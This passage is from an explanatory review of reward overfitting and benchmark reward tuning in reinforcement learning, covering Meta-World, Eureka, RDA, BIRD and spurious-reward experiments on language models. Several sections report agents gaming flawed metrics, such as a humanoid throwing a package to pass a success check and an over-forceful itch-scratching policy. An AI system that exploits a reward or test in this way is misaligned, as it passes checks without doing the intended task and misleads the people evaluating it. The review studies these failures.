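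They suspected that the benchmark's designers had added this survival bonus to help algorithms that choose actions partly at random, since those agents keep moving anyway. Their own method searches for policies with no randomness, and the bonus led it to policies that stood still, so they removed the bonus during training but kept it in the score. Booth and colleagues later recommended separating rewards in this way, using one to define the problem and another to help the algorithm learn.

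Mania and colleagues adapted the training reward to their own method but took their competitors' scores from earlier papers, where the other methods did not necessarily get the same treatment. Even a sensible change to the training reward can make a comparison less fair if only one side benefits from it.

### How benchmarks pass on their tuning

Researchers who never edit a reward can still inherit someone else's tuning. Meta-World, a widely used benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, is an unusually well-documented case because *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's designers wrote two generations of reference rewards.

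For the first version, V1, the designers wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, then adapted it to the other tasks. On some tasks, an agent could optimise the reward without reaching a high success rate. For V2, the designers wrote new rewards and aimed for PPO to succeed on every task within 20 million steps. When PPO fell short, they could add terms to the reward until it did well enough. PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Anyone who uses V2 is therefore using rewards that were tuned by trial and error with one algorithm.

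At some point V2 replaced V1 in the software, and later papers compared results from the two versions as if they came from the same benchmark. McLean and colleagues reran three methods for learning ten tasks at once, with ten seeds per method. The table gives success rates in percent. The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
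|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (on V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (on V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (on V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, Soft Modularization came last by almost 14 points. When all three methods used V2, it came first, but only 1.7 points ahead of MOORE. The change of reward accounts for all of Soft Modularization's rise but not for PaCo's fall, because both of PaCo's figures come from V2. McLean and colleagues elsewhere list PaCo's published score as 71.6, close to their own result, so the 85.4 may have been wrong for some other reason.

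The three methods finished in the same order on V1 and V2, so there is no sign that either reward favoured the wrong method. The published ranking was therefore misleading because it mixed the two rewards. The margins still changed a lot, with Soft Modularization's lead over PaCo falling from 45 points on V1 to 11 on V2.

The results on all 50 tasks are less clear. In one table, MOORE and Soft Modularization score almost the same on V2, at 65.3% and 65.8%, but in another MOORE scores 72.0%, which would leave it in the lead.

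All three methods build on SAC, so rewards tuned with PPO evidently helped a different kind of algorithm. This is evidence against severe overfitting to PPO, but it does not rule out a milder advantage for PPO, since nobody has written a third set of rewards with SAC to compare. McLean and colleagues think the V2 rewards helped because they are similar in size across tasks, which makes it easier for one network to estimate values for all of them. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for a single step reached about 1,200 on V1 but 10 on V2.

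McLean and colleagues also tested MAML and RL², two methods that train on some tasks so that they can adapt quickly to new ones. They showed no statistically significant difference on V2. On V1, MAML did about as well as on V2, but RL² did much worse, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input and V1 rewards can be very large. Someone who compared the two methods only on V1 would therefore conclude that MAML is better.

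An old result can become impossible to check once the reward function it used is lost. The PCGrad method had a published success rate of 90% on the ten Meta-World tasks, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5%. They think the original researchers used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

### A walking robot with each algorithm's reward

*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison in the invented table, using real algorithms. FastTD3 trains simulated humanoid robots quickly by learning from a large store of past experience, whereas PPO learns only from recent experience. The researchers trained both on the same walking reward, which they believed had been tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural gait, but FastTD3 learned one with abrupt arm movements that would have been unusable on a real robot.

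They then tuned the reward for FastTD3 by strengthening the penalties, and FastTD3 learned to walk smoothly. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly, and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. Each algorithm did well with the reward tuned for it and badly with the other.

This is a small demonstration. Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye and reported no measure of gait quality. They had no record of how the original reward was designed, and inferred from the two algorithms' behavior that it had been tuned for PPO. They used the original reward for most of their other experiments, including their comparisons with PPO. If it was tuned for PPO, those comparisons may understate what FastTD3 can do. They also warn that the return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice.

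A comparison can also affect which algorithm people use when they later tune rewards. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body movement, compares PPO, SAC and TD3 (the algorithm that FastTD3 speeds up) on a simulated humanoid imitating 13 recorded movements. All three used the same reward and the same hyperparameter file. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080, although their episodes ended up about equally long. Partly because of this result, the benchmark uses PPO with this reward as its default. There is no evidence that anyone tuned the reward for PPO. But people who start from the default and edit the reward will be tuning it with PPO, so any advantage PPO has could grow.

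### Seeds and neglected baselines

Researchers worried about comparisons between reinforcement-learning algorithms before they worried about tuned rewards. The usual reference for the earlier concern is *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018). Mania and colleagues cite it and another paper as evidence that results can change with the seed, the hyperparameters or even the implementation of the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues add the reward to this list.

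Mania and colleagues' results show how much seeds can matter. They chose hyperparameters on three seeds, as was common at the time. On a two-legged walking task called Walker2d, their method reached the target score after an average of 24,000 attempts. They then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds, and only about 20% of the runs succeeded. A method with that success rate would succeed on all three of three random seeds less than 1% of the time. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, but the three-seed result still made the method look better than it was.

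Unequal tuning makes this worse. The earlier arithmetic for picking the best of several equally good rewards also applies to picking the best of several versions of an algorithm. With the same noise and three seeds per version, a team that tries 20 versions of its own method and five of the baseline can expect its method to lead by about 4 points even if the two are equally good. If the team tests the baseline only with its published settings, the expected lead is about 11 points.

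Rerunning the experiments with new seeds would remove a lead that came from lucky seeds, but not one that came from the reward suiting the team's own method. A careful team might run a full hyperparameter search for the baseline and consider the comparison fair, even though it had spent months adjusting the reward while testing only its own method.

These problems have persisted partly because fixing them takes so much computing. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that experiments still produce misleading or unsupported claims despite many calls for improvement, and that a rigorous benchmark comparison often needs more computing than researchers have available. Testing every algorithm on several rewards would multiply the amount needed.

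### Random rewards that raise maths scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when people judge a reward with only one learner. Many teams train language models to solve maths problems by having a program check each final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Shao, Li and colleagues replaced this reward with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model many other teams had used for this research, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

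| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. With other model families, the worst rewards nearly always failed, and OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

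Shao and colleagues then tested two published training methods that use very little information about correct answers. Both consistently improved Qwen models but rarely helped other models. A researcher who had tested either method only on Qwen could reasonably have concluded that the model had learned mathematics from the reward, even though rewarding answers at random would have produced a similar result.

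The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far each one can go. According to the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, this clipping introduces a bias that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

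Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote its solutions as Python code in about 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards, although it could not run the code. Its original accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% code would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, and using code every time would have raised it by less than 12. The extra code alone can therefore explain only part of the 21-point gain. The rest would have to come from higher accuracy on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

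Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained problems from widely used benchmarks such as MATH-500, and warns that conclusions drawn from those benchmarks may be unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and describes random or incorrect rewards as activating shortcuts to memorised answers.

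One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On questions from the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the models' training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Contamination may not be the only explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 models with random rewards, starting from different stages of their original training. The effect depended on the starting stage, even when the models trained on identical answers and rewards. It also depended on whether the prompt included instructions for solving a maths problem.

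The baseline, meaning the model's score before training, may also have been too low. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that this model's starting score depends strongly on the prompt's format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined baselines in several papers including *Spurious Rewards*, argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the score that careful prompting can achieve without training.

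These experiments differ from hand-tuning a reward. They mainly varied the starting model and kept the training algorithm the same, and nobody adjusted the coin-toss reward to suit Qwen. The coin toss also isn't overfit compared with the correct reward, because the correct reward did better on Qwen too. But the experiments do show that we may learn very little about a reward from a good result with one learner.

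Less extreme rewards can be just as hard to judge from one model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the reward on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. A team that tested only Qwen would have concluded that these errors hardly matter.

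### Has anyone rerun published comparisons with new rewards?

To find out how often tuned rewards have misled readers, researchers could ask several teams to write new rewards for the tasks in a set of published comparisons, without seeing the original rewards. The researchers would then retrain every algorithm on every reward, score the agents on the task metric and count how often the published winner lost.

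McLean and colleagues' study is probably the closest to the proposed test. They retrained published methods on two full sets of rewards, V1 and V2, and scored the methods by success rate. But the two sets were not independent, since many of the same people worked on both, and the designers wrote V2 partly to fix problems with V1. Seo and colleagues tested two algorithms with each of two rewards, but they made the second reward by editing the first. Shao and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the published rewards and changing the learner.

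These studies and Booth and colleagues' gridworld experiments show that changing the reward can change the result of a comparison. It is still an inference that trial-and-error tuning has put the wrong algorithm ahead in published comparisons. On a shared benchmark, the team proposing a new algorithm usually did not write the reward. If that reward was tuned, the tuning may favour an older algorithm and make the new one look worse than it is.

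A comparison is more likely to produce a false winner when a team tests its own algorithm on a reward it wrote. Such papers can also be the hardest to check, because many of them leave out details needed to rerun the experiments, as did most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

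## Does automating the search remove the problem?

Automating the search does not remove the problem, because the software still trains agents on candidate rewards and keeps the ones that score best. It can also try hundreds of rewards for one task, far more than most people would. Machine-written rewards often beat hand-written ones, but researchers have mostly tested them with the same algorithm used in the search, so we can't tell how many are overfit to that algorithm.

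### From exhaustive search to language models

In the hunger and thirst grid, Singh and colleagues scored every reward on their list. An exhaustive search like this works only for rewards with very few weights. Twelve weights with ten possible values each would give a trillion combinations.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used genetic programming to search for reward functions written as short programs. The method repeatedly mutates and recombines the programs and keeps the best ones. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, flexible searches like this needed many evaluations, while more structured ones needed either someone to specify the form of the reward in advance or access to the agent's optimisation process.

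In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) kept the terms of each environment's standard reward and searched only over their weights. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. The first 100 had random reward weights, and the rest had weights chosen using a statistical model of the scores so far. For a simulated humanoid trained with SAC, this improved the distance travelled by 489% over a search that tuned only the hyperparameters.

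This search returns the best agent it has trained. Luck with random seeds matters less to someone who only wants that agent, because a policy that learned well by chance still works, and testing it on fresh episodes gives a fair estimate of its score. But a reward published for others to use has to work again in new training runs.

Faust and colleagues ran separate searches for SAC and PPO, but they do not report training either algorithm on the other's reward. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), searched for the best reward for a fixed neural network, then for the best network for that reward. The final reward and network are therefore chosen to suit each other, as they would be in joint tuning.

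### One iteration of Eureka

Ma and colleagues built Eureka, software that uses a language model to write the reward as code. The model can add, remove or rewrite any part of it, so researchers don't have to specify the reward's terms.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces one iteration on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm must press a button. The software gave a language model the task description and information about the environment, but not the reference reward. The model wrote eight reward functions, and the software checked that they ran. It then trained a PPO agent on each for a million steps and measured how often the agent pressed the button. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The software kept only the best and sent the model a summary of how that reward's components (for reaching, pressing and centring) had changed during training. The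 model used this summary to write a revised version.

In the original experiments, Ma and colleagues generated 16 rewards per iteration for five iterations, and ran the whole search five times. That makes 400 rewards for each task, compared with about four in the one-hour study of human experts.

Eureka gives the model a summary of the reward's components partly to fit the reward to the learner. Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's success depends on the algorithm, and argue that the model can make better edits if it knows how well the algorithm optimised each component. Suppose the pressing component stays at zero because PPO never brings the arm close enough to the button. The model might then increase the reward for reaching, even though another algorithm might have reached the button without that change. When Ma and colleagues removed the summary and gave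 the model only the task metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, so fitting the reward to the learner is apparently part of why Eureka works.

Eureka's search can also pick a reward that scored well by luck. With the same noise as in the earlier calculation, the best of 400 equally good rewards, each trained once, would score about 30 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by training five new agents on each final reward and averaging their results. On this test, Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

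The new agents all used PPO with the same hyperparameters as before, so these results are weak evidence about other learners. Someone had already tuned those hyperparameters to make the human-written rewards work well, so they should have favoured those rewards. That makes Eureka's advantage more impressive, but part of it may come from fitting its rewards to these particular settings.

### Selecting by the score that gets reported

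Eureka selects rewards using the task metric and then reports results on the same metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls such methods supervised. If the metric has a flaw, the search will tend to keep rewards that exploit it, and rerunning with new seeds will not reveal this because the same flaw affects every run.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid was meant to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. This counted as a success because the benchmark checked only whether the package arrived. A person watching a video would have noticed the throw, and most of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey did watch their agents.

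Lee and colleagues' own method, RDA, is unsupervised, meaning that the search has no access to the benchmark's score. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package, and rates videos of each agent on every subtask. The software keeps the reward whose agent has the highest average rating, and the model revises that reward based on what went wrong.

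In one iteration, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso and made only weak contact with its hands. The model responded by changing the reward so that moving the package forward earned reward only when both hands were touching it.

The researchers compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. Alignment in this table is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the agent followed the instruction.

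| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On HumanoidBench, RDA followed instructions much better than Eureka but didn't succeed more often. RDA had an advantage on alignment, though, because a vision-language model, GPT-5, rated videos during its search, and another from the same company, GPT-4.1, graded alignment afterwards. Eureka had no such ratings. RDA was therefore selecting by something close to the reported alignment measure, while Eureka was selecting by the reported success measure. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 could also have overlooked the same faults.

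Ma and colleagues also recognised that the task metric may not capture what people want. They used written human feedback to train a humanoid to run, then showed 20 people a video of it beside a humanoid trained on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with feedback, although it ran slightly slower.

### Six methods on 21 tasks

Comparing methods across papers is difficult because each paper uses its own language model, learner and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs different methods under the same conditions, and reported results for six of them: Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\* and CARD. The 21 tasks were ten from Meta-World, five standard movement tasks, four from Assistax (in which a robot helps a person with tasks such as eating) and two from HumanoidBench.

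The same language model wrote every reward. Each search produced eight rewards per iteration for five iterations and trained one agent on each reward, for a total of 40 agents, but CARD trained only four. CARD also ran only on Meta-World and the movement tasks. The researchers repeated each search ten times per task on those two sets and five times per task on the others.

REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. No other method consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given that it had about a tenth of the training.

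In this comparison, the supervised methods that ranked candidate rewards used the reported score to do so only on Meta-World, where that score was success rate. On the other 11 tasks, they ranked candidates by the return from the reference reward, while the researchers reported a separate measure, such as forward speed. A method that exploited the reference reward on those tasks would not automatically get a high reported score.

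For the test of 30 design choices mentioned earlier, the researchers switched each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied. The four that clearly helped were:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- selecting rewards by task success
- evaluating each agent at the point in training where it earned the highest return from its own reward

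If none of the 30 had any effect, we would expect fewer than one to look clearly helpful by chance, so at least some of these benefits are probably real. The benefit from selecting by task success is unsurprising, since this selection brings the search closer to the score the researchers report.

They also tested whether feedback between iterations helped. They gave Eureka a budget of 16 rewards on each of the ten Meta-World tasks and varied how many it wrote per round. On seven tasks, the best score was about the same whether the model wrote all 16 in one round or revised them over many. On the other three, a single round did worst. Ma and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from revision, since two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32 on average. On the easier tasks in BIRD, though, the search seems to gain little over writing many rewards and keeping the best.

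### A recipe that held up on other tasks

The BIRD researchers searched the 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, starting from RDA. The final version, ERA-U, beat RDA on those tasks by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. They made a supervised version, ERA-S, by changing one setting so that the reference reward ranked the candidates, and did no further tuning.

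The results on tasks not used for tuning matter more. The researchers compared every run of each method with every run of the others on the same task and converted the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks. They kept those places when the researchers removed the four tasks used for tuning, and when they removed all seven that they list as having played any part in development.

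Four of the remaining tasks had already been used to test one of the additions to ERA-U, the choice of checkpoint. They were among the nine tasks in the test of 30 design choices, where that choice helped most clearly. This overlap is unlikely to explain the ranking, because it concerns only one of five choices, and that choice has no effect on Assistax, where the software evaluates each agent only once.

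This is good evidence that the recipe for writing rewards was not overfit to four tasks. It is not evidence about any particular reward, however, because the language model wrote new rewards for every task.

Every method on a given benchmark also used the same learner. Meta-World and the movement tasks used PPO, HumanoidBench used FastTD3, and Assistax used a multi-agent version of PPO. ERA-U's configuration therefore worked reasonably well with learners it had not been tuned on, although the tasks also changed. Nobody trained FastTD3 on a reward written for PPO, or the reverse.

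The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak PPO setup on Meta-World because, they explain, a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between methods. So the size of the gap between a good and a bad reward depends on the learner, and some of the differences in BIRD might disappear with a better one. They also did not vary the language model, and they tested only robotic control.

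### Do the rewards move towards the reference reward?

If iteration were correcting mistakes about the task, we might expect the rewards to become more like the one the benchmark's designers wrote. The BIRD researchers tested this with EPIC distance, a measure that compares two reward functions without training an agent.

EPIC first removes one kind of shaping from both rewards, the kind that pays the agent for moving to a better state and charges it the same amount for moving back. (Shaping of this kind does not change the optimal policy.) It then calculates both rewards for the same set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next, and finds the correlation ρ between them. The distance is

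D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between two rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.71 between unrelated rewards, and 1 between exactly opposite ones.

The researchers took the best reward from each iteration of Eureka, RDA, CARD and the method from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, and compared it with the reference reward on 1,024 transitions from an agent that was already competent at the task. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for the first three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, so even the first rewards were quite similar to the reference.

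The rewards generally did not get closer to the reference with iteration. Over five iterations on Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On four movement tasks, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved away from the reference, those from the *Gran Turismo* method stayed about as far from it, and only CARD's moved closer. Rewards nearer to the reference did not lead to better scores either, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on the two sets of tasks.

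The search must therefore have improved the agents without recovering the reference reward. It may have fitted the rewards to PPO, or it may have found different, equally valid descriptions of the task. EPIC cannot distinguish these possibilities because its distance stays the same under many changes that can affect how well an agent learns, such as multiplying a reward by 100 or adding a constant to it.

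### High scores for strange behaviour

The reference reward is not always a good standard. Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents on whether the agent did the task (completion) and whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

The completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78), but much less on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). Some of this disagreement is probably rater error, since a video does not show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. In one clip, an agent that scored well for scratching an itch pressed at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

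On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But they gave nearly every humanoid the lowest naturalness rating, so the high-scoring ones did not stand out. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand provide stronger evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. No learning algorithm was involved, so the fault must be in the reference rewards for walking and crawling. The supervised methods used those same rewards to select candidates on these tasks.

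Using a vision-language model instead does not fully solve this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's completion ratings for policies with high benchmark scores differed from those scores by about 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. A search that depends on the model's ratings will be least reliable at distinguishing good policies from very good ones. In BIRD, the same language model wrote the rewards and rated the videos for RDA and ERA-U, so the same misinterpretation of a task could affect both stages.

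The human study was small, and both raters had co-written the paper. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Other people might rate the naturalness of a robot arm's movement quite differently, but most would agree that hopping backwards is not walking.

### The average search and the best one

A search can also give very different results each time it runs. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) measured this in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* for Eureka and their own unsupervised method, LEARN-Opt. In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes code for three measures of success, and the method picks the best reward by a vote among them.

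They ran each method ten times on five simulated tasks. During each search, every agent trained with A2C on seed 42. They then trained new agents on each of the ten final rewards, using four seeds the search had not used. The table gives the results on those four seeds, with the environment's default reward for comparison. Lower is better for the first two tasks.

| Task | Default | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
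|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering (distance from target) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet (share of steps open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search did worse than the default reward in all ten comparisons, while the best of ten searches did better in eight. Reporting only the best search would therefore give a very different impression from reporting the average. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that people need to run such a search several times. They used a small, cheap language model in these comparisons, but the average was also below the default with almost all the other models they tried.

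The figures for the best search are probably too high, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked the winner using the same four seeds on which they report its score. How much this matters depends on the task. For LEARN-Opt on Ant, the winner's score had a standard deviation of 0.42 between seeds, so the average of four seeds should have a standard deviation of only about 0.21. The averages for the ten rewards had a standard deviation of 2.5, so the rewards did differ in quality. For the cabinet, the winner's average should have a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the ten averages also had a standard deviation of 0.18, so much of the winner's lead there could be luck.

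Cardenoso and Caarls also found signs of overfitting to seed 42. In one version of LEARN-Opt, they replaced the measures of success it generated with their own metrics. The average reward from this version produced an Ant speed of 8.12 on seed 42, compared with 7.04 for the default reward. On the four new seeds, the speed was 7.01, so the advantage disappeared. The same happened with hovering, where the distance from the target was 0.35 on seed 42, compared with 0.42 for the default, but 0.46 on the new seeds.

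Eureka's rewards did worse on seed 42 in three of the five tasks, which is evidence that the seed wasn't simply an easy one. The paper gives no score for the default reward on that seed, which would have been a more direct check. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that LEARN-Opt's rewards may overfit the seed. They add that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the trained policy.

### Has anyone retrained machine-written rewards with another algorithm?

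The direct test would be to train one algorithm on the final rewards from a search that used a different algorithm. No known study from 2025 or 2026 clearly reports this test, though one may exist among the many recent papers on reward-writing software.

*MLREF* (2026) tests other kinds of transfer. It runs a complete search three times, keeps the reward from the best run, and trains on that reward from scratch with five seeds, for 20,000 epochs instead of the 3,000 used in the search. This checks whether the reward still works in longer runs and with new seeds, but not whether it works with a different algorithm, because all the training uses PPO.

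Eureka fits a reward to the learner, whereas *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the learning algorithm. The researchers tested four of the resulting training programs on nine movement tasks each. They warn that constants written into a program may not suit a task whose rewards are larger or smaller. A search over algorithms can apparently fit the learner to a reward in much the same way.

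*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a reward transfers between algorithms. Its experiments use rewards based on code from a language model and train agents with both PPO and SAC, but they test transfer only if both algorithms trained on the same finished reward. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret because the discount factor was 0.8 for PPO and 0.99 for SAC, and that difference alone could make a reward fail.

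## How can a study measure and report reward overfitting?

A study can measure reward overfitting by training agents on several rewards in several learning contexts and comparing their scores on the task metric. Booth and colleagues' gridworld experiments provide the basic design, and research on hyperparameters provides most of the necessary checks. The main obstacle is compute, because every score requires new training runs.

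### A table of rewards and contexts

Suppose the designer of the robot arm's reward kept a log of her edits. She plans to publish version 20 and wants to know whether it is overfit. She did all her tuning with PPO at γ = 0.99. She picks three earlier versions for comparison and trains ten agents on each of the four rewards in each of three contexts: PPO at γ = 0.99, PPO at γ = 0.9, and SAC. She then repeats the runs in the first context, where she did her tuning, with ten new seeds. The table gives invented success rates in percent.

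| Reward | PPO, γ = 0.99 (tuning seeds) | PPO, γ = 0.99 (new seeds) | PPO, γ = 0.9 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 90 | 84 | 52 | 38 |
| Version 12 | 78 | 77 | 70 | 66 |
| Version 5 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 44 |
| Version 1 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 57 |

On the new seeds, version 20's lead over version 12 falls from 12 points to 7. The 7-point lead is the fairer estimate because those runs played no part in her choice. But if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval for the lead runs from about −2 to 16. Version 12 might therefore be just as good in her own context, and if so, version 20 is a worse reward rather than an overfit one. With 40 seeds per reward, the interval would extend only about 4.5 points on either side of the estimated lead.

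Version 20 wins where she tuned it, but it averages 58% over the three contexts, compared with 71% for version 12. If that lead is real, version 20 is overfit.

She can also measure how far version 20 falls short of the best known alternative in each held-out context. The gap is 18 points at γ = 0.9 and 28 points with SAC. The true gap could be larger, because some reward she never tried might do better. It could also be smaller, because the alternative with the highest average may have scored well partly by chance. If the three alternatives were equally good, the highest of their ten-run averages would be about 2.7 points too high on average. To avoid this bias, she could use half the seeds to pick the alternative and the other half to measure the gap.

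The third measure is the rank correlation between contexts, which needs to be compared with a retest in the same context. Between the two sets of seeds in her own context, five of the six pairs of rewards keep their order, so Kendall's correlation is 0.67. Between the first column and either held-out context, only three pairs keep their order, so the correlation is 0. If noise alone had reordered the rewards, we would expect these correlations to be similar.

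Four rewards are too few for a reliable correlation, though. If she uses the new seeds for her own context, the correlations with the held-out contexts become 0.33 and −0.33, only because versions 1 and 5 have swapped places. Even with ten rewards, chance can easily move the correlation by 0.5 in either direction. The gap is more informative for a handful of rewards, and the correlation is better suited to hundreds.

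With that many rewards, a study can also correct for noise by using the ordinary correlation between scores instead of Kendall's, and dividing the correlation between two contexts by the square root of the product of their retest correlations. If scores in two contexts correlate at 0.4, and repeats correlate at 0.5 in one context and 0.8 in the other, the corrected correlation is 0.4/√(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. The original gridworld study reported no such retest.

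### Which contexts should a study include?

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a similar problem, in which researchers adapt a learning algorithm so closely to one test environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. They propose defining a distribution of environments, tuning on some samples from it and testing on new ones. They call adapting an algorithm to the whole target distribution fitting, and reserve the term overfitting for adaptation that improves test results at the expense of performance on that distribution. By this standard, the designer should state before testing which learners her reward is for. If she intends it only for PPO at γ = 0.99, the last two columns of her table don't count against it.

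To demonstrate their method, Whiteson and colleagues compared a learner that adjusts to the range of its sensor readings with one that uses a fixed range. They made many variants of three standard tasks by changing the scale of the readings, the amount of noise and the starting positions. For each task, they tried 3,024 configurations of each learner on 25 variants and tested each learner's best configuration on 100 new ones. The adaptive learner did much better than the fixed one and about as well as a learner that knew the exact ranges. In a single environment, a designer could have found the right fixed range by experiment, and the adaptive learner would have had no advantage. Because the robot designer tested only with PPO at γ = 0.99, she likewise could not see version 12's main strength, which is that it works in other settings.

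A researcher could sample some features of a context at random, such as a cube's weight, the friction of a table, the discount factor and the learning rate. Algorithms are harder to sample because they have no natural distribution. A study can include a few that people use and report the results for each separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each one.

Whiteson and colleagues describe an open and a secret version of their method. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution and can draw as many tuning environments as she likes, so she could adapt her work to that distribution even if it only roughly matches the conditions people care about. In the secret version, she gets a fixed set of tuning environments, and a neutral third party tests her work on others. The secret version gives better protection, but someone has to keep the distribution hidden, so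 it is more suitable for a competition than for a long-running benchmark.

They also warn against averaging scores that are on different scales. If one context measures success in percent and another measures distance in metres, changing metres to centimetres could change which reward has the higher average. The sign test avoids this by counting the contexts in which one reward beats the other. If two rewards were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine of ten contexts only about 2% of the time. But the test ignores the size of each win, so a reward could pass it and still fail disastrously in the tenth context.

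### What carries over from hyperparameter tuning?

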